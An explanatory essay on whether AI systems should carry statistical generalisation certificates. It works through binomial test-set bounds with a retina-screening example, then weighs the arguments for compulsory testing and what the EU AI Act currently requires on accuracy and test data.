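# Should AI systems be required to carry generalisation certificates, and what would the certificates have to show?

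## What is a generalisation certificate?

A generalisation certificate is a statement, at a given level of confidence, that a learned system's error rate on new cases from a defined source is below a given number. A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote, such as a spam filter fitted to old emails or a network that reads medical scans. Its developer can always measure how it does on those examples, but patients and loan applicants care about how it does on cases that nobody had seen when training ended. A certificate uses a count of observed errors to put an upper limit on the rate of future errors. Whether a government should require one depends on how much such a limit can establish.

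### Training data and new cases

Success on the training data is weak evidence that a system will do well on new data, because many different rules can fit the same training data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, illustrate this with mangoes at the market in Groningen. A buyer records the colour and softness of each mango tasted so far, along with whether it was good, and a learning algorithm looks for a rule that predicts whether the next one will be good. Any number of rules fit the tasted mangoes perfectly but disagree about the others. One of them is a lookup list that repeats the recorded verdict for every tasted mango and answers "bad" for all the rest, so it can't help the buyer choose a new one.

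Neural networks are flexible enough to do something close to this. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image-recognition network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, such as cats and ships. They then gave the training pictures random labels and trained the same network again with the same settings. Both versions scored 100% on their training data, so nobody could have told them apart by their training scores. On test pictures, the network trained with true labels got 85.75% right, while the one trained with random labels got 9.78%, about what guessing achieves with ten classes.

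Random labels are an extreme case. Large networks trained on real labels often generalise well even when they fit the training data perfectly, and Sterkenburg and colleagues describe how the reason is still disputed. Classical theory guarantees a small gap between training error and error on new cases when the algorithm chooses from a limited class of rules. The class available to a modern network is so large that the guarantee becomes vacuous, meaning too loose to be informative.

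### The parts of a certificate

The loss is a number that measures how bad a single output is. For a yes-or-no decision, it is usually 0 if the output is right and 1 if it is wrong. For a predicted quantity, it might be the distance from the correct value. The designer chooses the loss. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, railway and car industries, suggests that a safety-related system may need a loss that penalises harmful mistakes more than harmless ones.

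Training error is the average loss over the training cases. The true error rate is the average loss over all the cases that the source could produce, or in symbols

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D}\,[\,\text{loss}(f(X),Y)\,],$$

where $f$ is the system, $X$ an input, $Y$ the correct answer and $D$ the source. Statisticians call this quantity the population risk. Delseny and colleagues warn that it is not risk in the safety engineer's sense, which combines how often a failure happens with how severe it is. Nobody can observe the true error rate, because nobody has all the cases. The most that anyone can do is bound it.

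To get from a sample to its source, most certificates assume that the cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same unchanging source. This is a strong assumption, since two photographs of the same patient's eyes are not independent, and neither is the weather on consecutive days. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independent sampling the only unverifiable assumption in the theory and leaves the user to judge whether it holds in each application.

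Suppose that a company has built a program that looks at photographs of the retina and decides whether the patient should see a specialist. A certificate for it might read: "On photographs of adult patients from this network of clinics and this model of camera, version 3.2 of the program makes the wrong referral decision in at most 1.45% of cases, at 95% confidence, provided that the test photographs were an i.i.d. sample of such photographs." This names the system, down to the version, since retraining would produce a different one. It names the source of cases, and it fixes the loss, which here counts a missed disease and a needless referral as equally bad. The last two parts are the upper limit and the confidence level. The general form is

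$$\Pr\big(R(f) \le U(S)\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $S$ is the sample, $U(S)$ is the limit computed from it, and $\delta$ is the permitted rate of false statements, 0.05 at 95% confidence.

An ordinary test score lacks most of these parts, and it is often unclear which questions the score is meant to cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates two measures for language models. Benchmark accuracy is performance on one fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A generalisation certificate always concerns the wider population. Estimates of generalised accuracy are more uncertain, because the choice of benchmark questions was partly luck, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without differing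 clearly on the population.

### The test-set bound

The simplest certificate comes from testing the system on cases that were not used to build it. Langford derives this certificate using only the mathematics of coin flips, following a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

Freeze the system and draw $m$ fresh cases. If the true error rate is $p$, each case is like the flip of a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability $p$. The number of errors $K$ then follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of seeing $k$ errors or fewer is

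$$\Pr(K \le k) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j} p^{j} (1-p)^{m-j}.$$

This probability shrinks as $p$ grows, because a worse system is less likely to make so few errors. The upper limit is the value of $p$ at which the probability, calculated for the observed number of errors, falls to $\delta$.

Say the retina program makes 20 errors on 2,000 fresh photographs, an observed rate of 1%. Here is how several candidate values of the true error rate fare:

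| True error rate | Expected errors in 2,000 | Probability of 20 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 20 | 56% |
| 1.2% | 24 | 24% |
| 1.45% | 29 | 5% |
| 2.0% | 40 | 0.03% |

The result is quite compatible with a true rate of 1.2%, but it would be very unlikely if the true rate were 2%. The probability of a result this low or lower falls to 5% at a true rate of about 1.45%, which is the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) limit.

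The limit falls below the true error rate only when the system makes unusually few errors on the sample. Whatever the true rate is, there is at most a 5% chance that the number of errors lands in the lowest 5% of its distribution. In every other case, the procedure does not rule out the true rate, and the limit is at or above it. Langford calls the bound "essentially, perfectly tight". Unless the true error rate is very small, the limit is too low in almost exactly the permitted 5% of samples, so the bound can hardly be tightened.

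Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963, gives a rougher limit that needs only a pocket calculator:

$$R(f) \le \frac{k}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For 20 errors in 2,000, the square root is 0.027, so the limit is about 3.7%, more than two and a half times the exact limit from the same data.

The difference comes from how much each method assumes about the spread of the results. With 2,000 cases, the standard deviation of the observed error rate is about 1.1 percentage points if the true rate is 50%, but only about 0.2 points if the true rate is 1%. Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that each loss lies between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for the widest spread at every error rate. The binomial calculation accounts for the narrower spread near zero. The two methods give much closer results at moderate error rates. Langford's example is a classifier with 38 errors in 100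 cases. At 90% confidence, the Hoeffding-type formula gives a range of 26% to 50% for the true rate, and the exact calculation gives 30% to 47%. For a system with no errors in 2,000 cases, the exact upper limit is 0.15%, while Hoeffding's is still 2.7%.

If an authority accepted error rates up to 2%, the retina program would pass under the exact limit but fail under Hoeffding's. Its maker would need roughly 74,000 test photographs, with the same 1% of errors, to bring Hoeffding's limit down to 1.45%. For right-or-wrong losses, there is little reason to use Hoeffding's rougher limit now that any computer can do the binomial sum. Hoeffding's inequality is useful for graded losses, such as a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of a summary, where the binomial distribution does not apply. But as Gorriz points out in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026), using the worst-case range is needlessly conservative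 when the loss varies little, and limits that take the variance into account can be tighter.

Two common ways of calculating the upper limit can mislead. Many statistical packages report a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) sets out how this interval allots half of the permitted failure rate to each end. For 20 errors in 2,000, its upper end is about 1.54%, which is higher than necessary because the interval also includes a lower limit that a certificate does not need. The textbook shortcut of treating the number of errors as if it followed a bell curve gives about 1.37%, which is a little too low. With zero observed errors, the shortcut gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the system is perfect.

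The test cases must also be fresh. Langford describes the bound as a game in which a learner has to commit to a system before seeing the test cases, and a verifier then draws them. If the developer adjusts the system after looking at the results, or tries many versions and reports the best one, the coin-flip argument no longer holds. The argument also doesn't carry over directly to cross-validation, in which a developer repeatedly trains on most of a dataset and tests on the remainder, because the training sets overlap and the results are not independent. Even an honest developer will find it hard to get fresh test cases for a system that learns from large parts of the internet. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined a widely used set of 500 programming problems from public code repositories. Every frontier model tested could reproduce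 the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some of the tasks. OpenAI compared this to showing students the exam in advance, and it stopped reporting scores on the set. The binomial formula would still turn such a score into a limit, but the limit would not be valid for new problems.

Some certificates need no held-out data. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021), by Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, explains that PAC-Bayes bounds can be computed from the training data alone, though in their usual form they cover a randomised version of the system. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives a newer bound for a single fixed model that checks another model's answers. This bound stays valid even if the developer selects the checking model after seeing the certification sample.

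### What the 95% refers to

The confidence level describes the procedure. If a laboratory repeated the test many times with the same frozen program, each time drawing 2,000 fresh photographs, counting the errors and computing a limit, the limits would vary. One might be 1.3% and another 1.6%, but at least 95% of them would be at or above the true error rate. This follows the statistician Jerzy Neyman's definition of confidence intervals. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* distinguishes the procedure, which is random, from any single interval it produces, which is fixed.

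It does not follow that the program's true error rate has a 95% chance of being below 1.45%. The true rate is a fixed number, and 1.45% is either above it or not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists this reading as a common fallacy. Assigning such a probability also requires a prior distribution, which is an assumption about how plausible the various error rates were before the test. Even people who write about statistics can easily make this mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, cites a 1999 study in which Ferrill and colleagues presented a version of it as the correct interpretation.

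The 95% figure accounts only for the chance that a random sample of test photographs was unrepresentative. It does not mean that 95% of the program's decisions are right, or that the limit holds at 95% of clinics. If the test photographs came mostly from one clinic, or if the clinics later buy a different camera (an example of distribution shift), the chance that the statement is false may be far higher than 5%, and the calculation will not show this.

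The long-run reading is convenient for an authority that receives many certificates. Among 1,000 systems with valid 95% certificates, it should expect up to about 50 to have a true error rate above the certified limit, and it will not know which ones. If that is too many, it can ask for a higher confidence level, such as 99.9%, which raises the limit for 20 errors in 2,000 only from 1.45% to about 1.9%.

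### Robustness proofs, audits and legal certificates

A generalisation certificate is easily confused with other kinds of certificate. A robustness certificate, for example, is a proof about small changes to one input. It might show that changing a particular photograph by less than a certain amount does not affect the program's output. It is meant to guard against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. It does not show that the output was right. A program that answers "no referral" to every photograph is perfectly robust, but it misses every patient who needs a specialist. A program with a true error rate of 1% may still fail when an attacker alters a few pixels, because that rate applies to the source that the generalisation certificate describes, where doctored photographs hardly ever occur.

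Even researchers who work on generalisation use the term in different ways. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, define a generalisation certificate in theory as "a tight, computable upper bound on the population risk". But they judge existing bounds too loose for practical neural networks, so they instead certify a score for how stable the model's training loss remains under small changes to its parameters. A cryptographic proof shows that the provider computed the score correctly. In their experiments the score correlates with good generalisation, but it does not estimate or bound the error rate.

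Unlike a generalisation certificate, an audit of a company's procedures assesses how the company is managed. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, the auditor checks such things as whether the company assigns responsibility, keeps records and reviews incidents. A company can do all of this well and still sell a program that is wrong in one case out of five, and a careless company may have a very accurate program, because a management standard sets no error rate.

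"Certificate" can also mean the legal document that a certifying body issues after a conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider or an outside body shows that a product meets its legal requirements. Its authority comes from the body that issues it, and the requirements it covers may not include a limit on errors. A generalisation certificate needs no issuer, because anyone with the frozen system and a fresh sample can compute one. Delseny and colleagues likewise use "certification" in a broad sense that need not involve an outside authority. A law could combine the two kinds of certificate by making the statistical limit part of the evidence that the certifying body has to examine.

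## Why should law or ethics require one?

While the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, called for a similar law, with a statistical test on freshly drawn cases as the compulsory core of every conformity assessment. Nessler and Hochreiter are machine-learning researchers. Doms works for TÜV AUSTRIA, an inspection company that sells a certificate for AI systems and stood to gain from such a law, so the argument deserves a close look.

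### The argument for compulsory tests

The argument starts from the fact that learned software is harder to check than written software. A programmer writes a function with a clear goal, colleagues can read it, and ideally someone proves it correct. A learned function comes from a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers to fit the data, often by minimising a quantity other than the one users care about. Small changes in the starting values or settings can produce a very different function. An engineer can't tell from the finished numbers how the function will treat a new input, and it may get an input wrong even if that input lies between several it handles correctly. Nessler and colleagues make exceptions for linear methods, functions with few parameters, and special cases where someone can write a formal specification and check a network against it.

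This premise depends on the state of the art. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the internal mechanisms behind a network's outputs. If they could predict its errors from its parameters, there would be less need to test it on samples. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Grote, Genin and Sullivan consider such research too young to settle questions of reliability soon.

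If nobody can derive a system's error rate, it has to be measured on fresh cases from the situations in which people will use the system. These cases have to stay out of the training process, and the engineers who design the system must not know them. Nessler and colleagues illustrate the need with a knife whose maker trained it on apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons. It can't cut one variety of apple, it squashes crooked cucumbers, and it mostly fails outside the kitchen. "Cutting vegetables" describes the knife's purpose, but a buyer needs to know how often it fails in a private European household, and the figure for a commercial kitchen would be different.

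On this view, a law that requires only documents can make matters worse. The provider describes the system's purpose, data and risk management, an assessor approves the file, and buyers assume that someone has checked how often the system is wrong. Nessler and colleagues call an assessment that creates such false trust "at best naive and at worst grossly negligent". This is the least secure step in their argument, because they cite no evidence of how buyers interpret approvals. But their conclusion depends only on the weaker claim that documents can't replace measuring how often the system is wrong.

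An assessor would need a description of the application, a minimum performance requirement and a test on independent random cases. The description must be precise enough for someone to draw random cases from it, and for independent engineers who know the field to understand it in the same way. For a medical system, it might have to cover the specification of the X-ray machine, the instructions for positioning patients and the patients' ethnicity. The performance requirement should come from an analysis of the risks. In ordinary engineering, that analysis takes the likelihood of a fault as given. For a learned system, the analyst has to decide how often a fault such as a missed disease would be tolerable, and that rate becomes the requirement against which the test result is judged. Nessler and colleagues leave open who should set the requirement, and a developer that did its own risk analysis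 could set a lenient one.

### Fixed test sets and representative training data

Nessler and colleagues reject the idea of running every product on one large, carefully balanced test set, though this could save an authority money. Researchers use fixed public test sets to compare training methods, whereas a certificate concerns one finished product. Once sales depend on the score, nobody can rule out that information about the test set leaks into training. OpenAI found this problem with SWE-bench Verified, even though no legal approval depended on the score. Grote and colleagues say that a developer can use a test set only once. Keeping the set secret would only slow the leak, because a developer who fails and tries again has already learned something from the first result.

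Lawmakers have also tried to secure fairness by requiring "representative" training data. Nessler and colleagues call this a fallacy too. Even if a training set mirrors the population exactly, its examples don't all influence the result equally, and some algorithms, such as support vector machines, give certain examples much more weight by design. A developer may get a better system from a deliberately unbalanced set, such as one with extra examples of a rare disease. Only a test of the finished system can establish whether it is accurate or discriminates against anyone.

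They also call any direct restriction on the design of the training set futile at best, which seems too strong. A system that has seen almost no patients from some group may well do badly on that group, and inspecting the training data can reveal the gap before anyone pays for a test. Such a gap is a useful warning sign, though it doesn't measure how well the system performs.

The European Parliament's draft that they criticised became the EU AI Act in 2024. The final text still requires "sufficiently representative" data and an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It requires high-risk systems to be tested against predefined thresholds, but it sets no error rate and doesn't require a fresh random sample. It leaves much of the detail to European standards. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that general standards can't set thresholds for every field, so standards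 for each sector will have to specify the operating conditions and acceptance criteria.

### Unmeasured risk and the burden of proof

The charge of gross negligence suggests a moral argument that doesn't depend on European law. People who expose others to a serious risk owe them reasonable care, which includes measuring the risk when that is practical. If a clinic installs the retina program without testing it on new patients, and its true error rate happens to be only 0.5%, the patients are lucky, but the clinic had no grounds for expecting so low a rate. The patients also couldn't weigh the risk or refuse it, because nobody could tell them what it was.

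Medicine has many unmeasured risks, and few patients know how often their own doctor misreads a scan, which counts against making the duty absolute. But every copy of a program makes the same mistake at every clinic that installs it, so the mistake can reach far more patients than one doctor's bad habit. A frozen program is also easier to test than a doctor, because it can process 2,000 photographs in minutes. The duty is therefore strongest where the possible harm is serious and a test costs little by comparison, and it hardly applies to a program that recommends music.

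Someone has to bear the consequences while the error rate is unknown, and El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* that it should be the developer. They urge regulators to adopt a "presumption of non-compliance", under which a large AI model counts as breaking the law until its developer proves otherwise to a well-funded, independent agency. They say that essentially all mature industries, including aircraft and pharmaceuticals, already work this way. Otherwise, civil society has to prove that a company has broken the law, and it often lacks the money, expertise and data to do so.

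El-Mhamdi and colleagues have privacy and discrimination laws in mind, so extending the presumption to error rates is a further step. It is easier in one respect, because a developer could more readily rebut a presumption about error rates. The maker of the retina program, for example, could do so with 2,000 new photographs. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that large models trained on user-generated data can't be both highly accurate and secure. A developer of such a model could hardly ever rebut their presumption, and they call for a moratorium on deploying these models at scale.

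They would not take a generalisation certificate as proof of safety, however. They criticise theorems that rest on unrealistic assumptions, such as i.i.d. data, and they doubt that tests can cover what users will ask, since about 15% of each day's Google searches are new. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because a random sample bounds the error rate over the whole source of queries, including those nobody has typed yet, as long as the source stays the same. But a random sample is likely to miss rare disastrous faults. A fault that affects one query in 100,000 has only about a 2% chance of appearing in a sample of 2,000.

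### Accuracy and explanation in medicine

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that demonstrated accuracy can matter more in medicine than explanations, which some critics of opaque systems prefer to error rates. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, reconstruct the argument as an analogy with drugs. Doctors often know that a treatment is associated with a benefit but have little theory to explain it and no clear view of the mechanism. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Medicine handles this ignorance with randomised trials, so by analogy careful tests should be able to do the same for learned systems, which are similarly opaque.

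Explanations can also mislead. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because a plausible theory of how breast cancer spreads implied that they should remove as much tissue as possible. Trials later showed that less drastic operations worked as well. If doctors insist on systems they can understand and these turn out to be less accurate, doctors will miss more diagnoses.

Ratti and Zuchowski point out that the analogy with drugs does not prove that trials will work for AI. Experience has shown that trials work for drugs even though drugs are opaque and lack a theory, but neither property implies that trials will work. They therefore treat the comparison as a source of research methods and describe a trial that follows it closely. Researchers randomly assigned 80,033 women in a mammography programme to have their scans read either by two people or by one person with an AI system. Initial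 results showed similar rates of cancer detection in the two groups and much less work for staff in the AI group.

A trial like this measures how well screening works with the program and the radiologists together, which a certificate for the program alone can't show. Grote and colleagues likewise distinguish predictions from decisions. A clinician combines the program's output with other evidence, and may trust it too much or too little. To learn whether clinicians decide better with the program, researchers would ideally run randomised trials, though these raise their own methodological problems. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians who work with an opaque system more accurate. A trial could test this by giving the explanations to some clinicians and withholding them from others. London's argument therefore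 supports a certificate as one piece of evidence in medicine, alongside tests of the whole clinical process.

Philosophers who defend "computational reliabilism" reach a similar position by a different argument. Duran (2023) develops this account, which holds that people are justified in believing a system's output when they have identified suitable indicators of its reliability. The indicators that Grote and colleagues list include formal validation, tests under varied conditions, the record of past use and expert judgement. A generalisation certificate would contribute to formal validation. Their survey concludes that researchers have neither the technical tools nor a clear enough grasp of the concepts to give clean guarantees of reliability. But they use "reliability" broadly, to cover changed conditions and the way people use the output. They accept that a developer with plenty of data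 kept strictly out of training can reliably estimate accuracy on an unchanged source.

### What a certificate adds to a benchmark score

Developers already publish benchmark scores, but Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) argue in *Controllable AI* that these measure typical behaviour on a fixed test set, which developers can overfit or game, whereas a certificate comes with a plain statement of the conditions under which it can fail. They think regulators could begin to require certificates before deployment without waiting for the harder research problems to be solved.

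Their guarantees come from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems by feedback, and they describe these guarantees as independent of any particular distribution of prompts. A generalisation certificate doesn't have this advantage, because it is always tied to one source of cases. The description also doesn't fit all of their examples. One method estimates which outputs a user can steer a language model towards, and its more general version draws the opening prompts at random from a specified distribution.

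The point about stated conditions does carry over. A reader can't tell from a score of 99% when it has stopped applying. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) defines a certificate as a bound with its assumptions and scope, so that it lapses when the developer upgrades the model or the mix of tasks changes. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) compares a certificate to the calibration record kept with a measuring instrument, and the certificate in its worked example is due for recalibration after ninety days. If a clinic buys a new camera, its staff can see from the retina program's certificate that the limit no longer covers them. The conditions have to be specific for this to work, because a certificate for "photographs of patients in Europe" would not warn them.

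### Compulsory certificates or honest testing?

The arguments so far imply that developers should measure error rates on fresh cases and report them honestly. They don't yet show that the law should require anyone to produce a certificate. Nessler and colleagues themselves believe that most serious commercial providers are already trying to follow their principles.

An honest test already provides most of what a certificate needs. Stating the upper limit on the error rate also exposes a common way of misleading people with true figures. A system that made no errors in 20 cases and one that made none in 2,000 both score 100%, but at 95% confidence the upper limits on their error rates are about 14% and 0.15%.

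The case for making the certificate compulsory also depends on incentives. A developer who skips the test saves money, and buyers can't easily tell, so careful competitors are at a disadvantage. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that developers can't earn trust by vouching for themselves, and that buyers and investors have no consistent way to reward the trustworthy ones. It proposes independent certification but acknowledges the objection that regulation may be more legitimate than a voluntary scheme. Voluntary schemes can also keep their criteria private. According to *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), the full catalogue that TÜV AUSTRIA developed with the university in Linz is closed to the public, so outside auditors can't use it to certify a system. If the law required certificates, the criteria would have to be public.

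The duty could also be weaker than the one Nessler and colleagues want. A law might make developers publish the upper limit, whatever it is, and leave the judgement to buyers. That would suit hospitals, which can compare suppliers. It would do little for loan applicants, who don't choose the bank's software. An acceptance threshold would protect them better, but some authority would have to choose the number and defend it.

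### Decisions about one person

Suppose a patient learns that the retina program is wrong in at most 1.45% of cases. She may object that she has learned nothing about her own eyes. Vandenburgh's *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) develops this complaint philosophically, arguing that a reliable model, like bare statistics, can fail to provide knowledge. A ticket holder who believes her lottery ticket will lose is almost certainly right, but many philosophers deny that she knows it before the draw. Grote and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. On pictures from the same collection, it could be right nearly every time without having a good basis for classifying any particular animal.

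A program with a low overall error rate can also be wrong in a large share of its referrals. If 200 of 10,000 patients need a specialist, the program might refer 175 of them, miss 25, and refer 75 people who don't need to go. Those 100 errors give an overall error rate of 1%, but 75 of the 250 referrals are wrong, so the relevant rate for a patient who has just been referred is 30%. A certificate can cover the error rate among referrals instead if the law or the buyer requires it, but that rate still describes a group of patients with the same result, not any one patient.

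Defenders of certificates can reply that the certificate is meant to justify the clinic's decision to use the program at all. The clinic makes that decision for thousands of patients at once, so an average over thousands of patients is the right kind of evidence. Doctors already act on blood tests with known error rates, and patients mostly accept this because the aim is to help them and a second test can correct a mistake. Nessler and colleagues leave it to the physician to judge whether an individual case falls within the conditions of the test and whether the result is plausible.

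This reply is much less convincing for a court. A judge who sentences someone based on a risk score holds that person responsible for what similar people did, and a lower error rate doesn't make that fair. Grote and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about how far judges should rely on such scores. Two proposals would require more than an error rate. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) describes a certificate that also covers how faithful and stable the system's explanations are, and that requires the system to hand over a case or abstain when the case falls outside the certified limits. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) would let a public system make a flat assertion about a case only if it had adequate support that an auditor could recheck. A statistical guarantee would count as support only if the agreed rules specified a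 sound inference from it to that case.

A low error rate is not enough to justify a decision that punishes or blames someone, but it may still be necessary. A plausible explanation does little for a defendant if the system is wrong in one case out of three, and without a test nobody would know the error rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a certified failure limit for AI regulation, likewise leaves fairness and explanation to separate rules.

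### The cost of testing

A compulsory test costs money and delays systems that could benefit people. Marco Huber of the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation reviewed the paper by Nessler and colleagues and supported its case for testing each application, but he warned that the AI Act's broad scope and strict requirements could hinder innovation and the development of useful systems. Nessler and colleagues say that a large effort is inevitable for many applications, and they report from pilot projects that even advanced developers find it very hard to document everything in a certifiable way.

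The effort needed to certify a system depends mainly on the error threshold. If the system makes no errors in the test, a developer needs 299 fresh cases to certify an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence. For 0.1% the number is about 3,000, and for one in a million it is about 3 million. Real systems make mistakes, so they need more. A program with a true error rate of 0.5% would get through 299 cases without an error only about 22% of the time. Specialists may have to establish the correct answer for every case, and for a rare disease there may not be enough new patients. Grote and colleagues point out that testing has another drawback when data are scarce, because the developer can't use the test cases to improve the system.

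To reduce the burden, Nessler and colleagues would let testers draw critical cases more often than they occur in practice, or use some synthetic ones, if a precise mathematical argument shows that the result remains valid. Alves (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, tried a related procedure on two AI systems in industry. The procedure sets limits based on the business requirements, draws a stratified random sample and computes a confidence interval for the system's performance. After interviews with AI experts, Alves judged it feasible and valuable. The trial is evidence that statistical statements about performance can be practical outside a laboratory, but two systems are too few to show how burdensome a general duty would be.

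The strongest reason for caution is that keeping a system out can also harm people. In a town without an eye specialist, a program with a certified error limit of 5% might save the sight of people whom nobody would otherwise examine, but a national threshold of 2% would exclude it. In a city where specialists are wrong in only 1% of cases, the same threshold could admit a program that does worse than the doctors it replaces.

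## What do AI laws and courts require now?

Neither the EU AI Act nor the American state laws on frontier AI set an error threshold like the 2% in the example of the two eye clinics, though aviation and medical regulators have their own rules. The Act requires tests and a declared level of accuracy but lets the provider choose the numbers. American courts have more experience with error rates, which they have used to judge scientific evidence since 1993. In 2016 a group of presidential advisers judged fingerprint examiners by an upper limit on their error rate, the same kind of limit that a generalisation certificate gives.

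### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

Apart from its outright bans, the Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as programs that sort job applications, score exams or assess credit, and safety components in products such as surgical robots. The law divides these systems into those with sensitive uses listed in Annex III and those covered by older product laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices. A bank's credit-scoring program belongs to the first group. The retina program belongs to the second if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, as most diagnostic software does.

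*Article 9* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to identify and reduce risks and to test the system before selling it. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which is the closest the Act comes to requiring a certificate. Because the threshold must be set in advance, a provider can't run the test first and then choose a number the system has already met. But the provider chooses the threshold, which only has to be appropriate to the system's purpose, and the Article doesn't explain what makes a threshold probabilistic.

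Companies could therefore use very different tests and still claim to have followed Article 9. One company might require an upper limit on the error rate below 2%, at 95% confidence. Another might require at least 98% correct answers on the test set, with no allowance for luck in the choice of cases. If each company tested a program with a true error rate of 2.5% on 200 random cases, the program would pass the second company's test about 44% of the time. It would pass the first company's test less than 1% of the time, because it would have to make no errors.

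Article 9 also requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who decides. In practice the provider judges first, because it runs the risk management system. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), an article on the draft law, argues that such judgements need civic legitimacy, including guidance or involvement from regulators and a say for the people affected. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects the duty to the established safety regulation principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. On that reading, the acceptable error rate varies between systems because the cost of improvement varies. A provider could hardly show that further improvement wasn't worth the cost without a sound estimate of how often its system is wrong.

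### Test data and declared accuracy

*Article 10* requires test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties" and take account of the setting in which people will use the system. The Act defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation", which gives some legal support to keeping test cases out of training. But the Act doesn't require a random draw, and a test set can look representative without being a random sample. Someone who picks 2,000 photographs by hand, so that the patients' ages match the population, may still have picked the sharpest photographs, which would make the binomial limit invalid.

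An official guide from Spain shows how a careful developer could go wrong. AESIA's *Accuracy guideline* (2025), a non-binding document from the Spanish agency that supervises AI, works through the example of a program that detects false complaints. Some of its advice would suit a certificate well. The developer keeps test cases out of tuning and gives every complaint an identifier computed from its text, so that the same complaint can't appear in both the training and the test set. (Near-copies would still get through, since changing one word produces a new identifier.)

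The developer in the example also collects complaints in equal proportion from each territory, to avoid a bias towards the populous ones. If this means equal numbers, the average test error no longer estimates the national error rate. For example, if 90% of complaints come from a region where the program is wrong 12% of the time, and the other 10% from a region where it is wrong 2% of the time, the national error rate is 11%. A test with equal numbers from the two regions would show about 7%. A statistician could correct the figure by weighting the regions, if the developer had recorded how it chose the cases.

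The guide lets the provider choose the metric, and its example uses the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen true complaint as more credible than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. It doesn't show how many honest people's complaints the program will label false, because that depends on the cutoff score for that label. The guide also recommends that providers document the model's uncertainty, meaning the confidence the program assigns to its outputs. This differs from a certificate's confidence level, which describes the test. The guide has a section on statistical significance, but providers don't have to follow any of the guide.

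Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare the level and the metric in the instructions for use. Recital 74, in the Act's explanatory preamble, ties the appropriate level to the intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The state of the art depends on how well other systems perform, so if every available diagnostic program misses a third of the cases of some rare disease, one that does the same may still count as state of the art.

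The declaration doesn't have to include a confidence level or the number of test cases, so a clinic couldn't tell whether a declared accuracy of 99% came from 100 photographs or 2,000. Article 15 does direct the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) is meant to inform that work by bringing the law's terms closer to those of machine-learning research.

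### What an EU certificate attests

The provider's technical file must contain much of the information needed to compute a generalisation certificate. *Annex IV* requires the system's version, the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics and the reasons for choosing them. The file must also give the expected accuracy, both overall and for the specific groups on whom the system will be used, and include the test logs and all test reports, signed and dated. Complete logs would reveal whether a provider had tried twenty versions on the same cases and reported only the best. But Annex IV doesn't require an upper limit or a confidence level, so a file that gives accuracy only as percentages could satisfy it.

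Often nobody outside the company checks the file before the system goes on sale. Under *Article 43*, the makers of most Annex III systems, including credit-scoring and recruitment programs, assess their own compliance. Makers of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied the relevant European standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. A medical device goes through the existing procedure for medical devices, which will also cover the AI Act's requirements. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III systems, but it must first consider whether the notified bodies have enough capacity.

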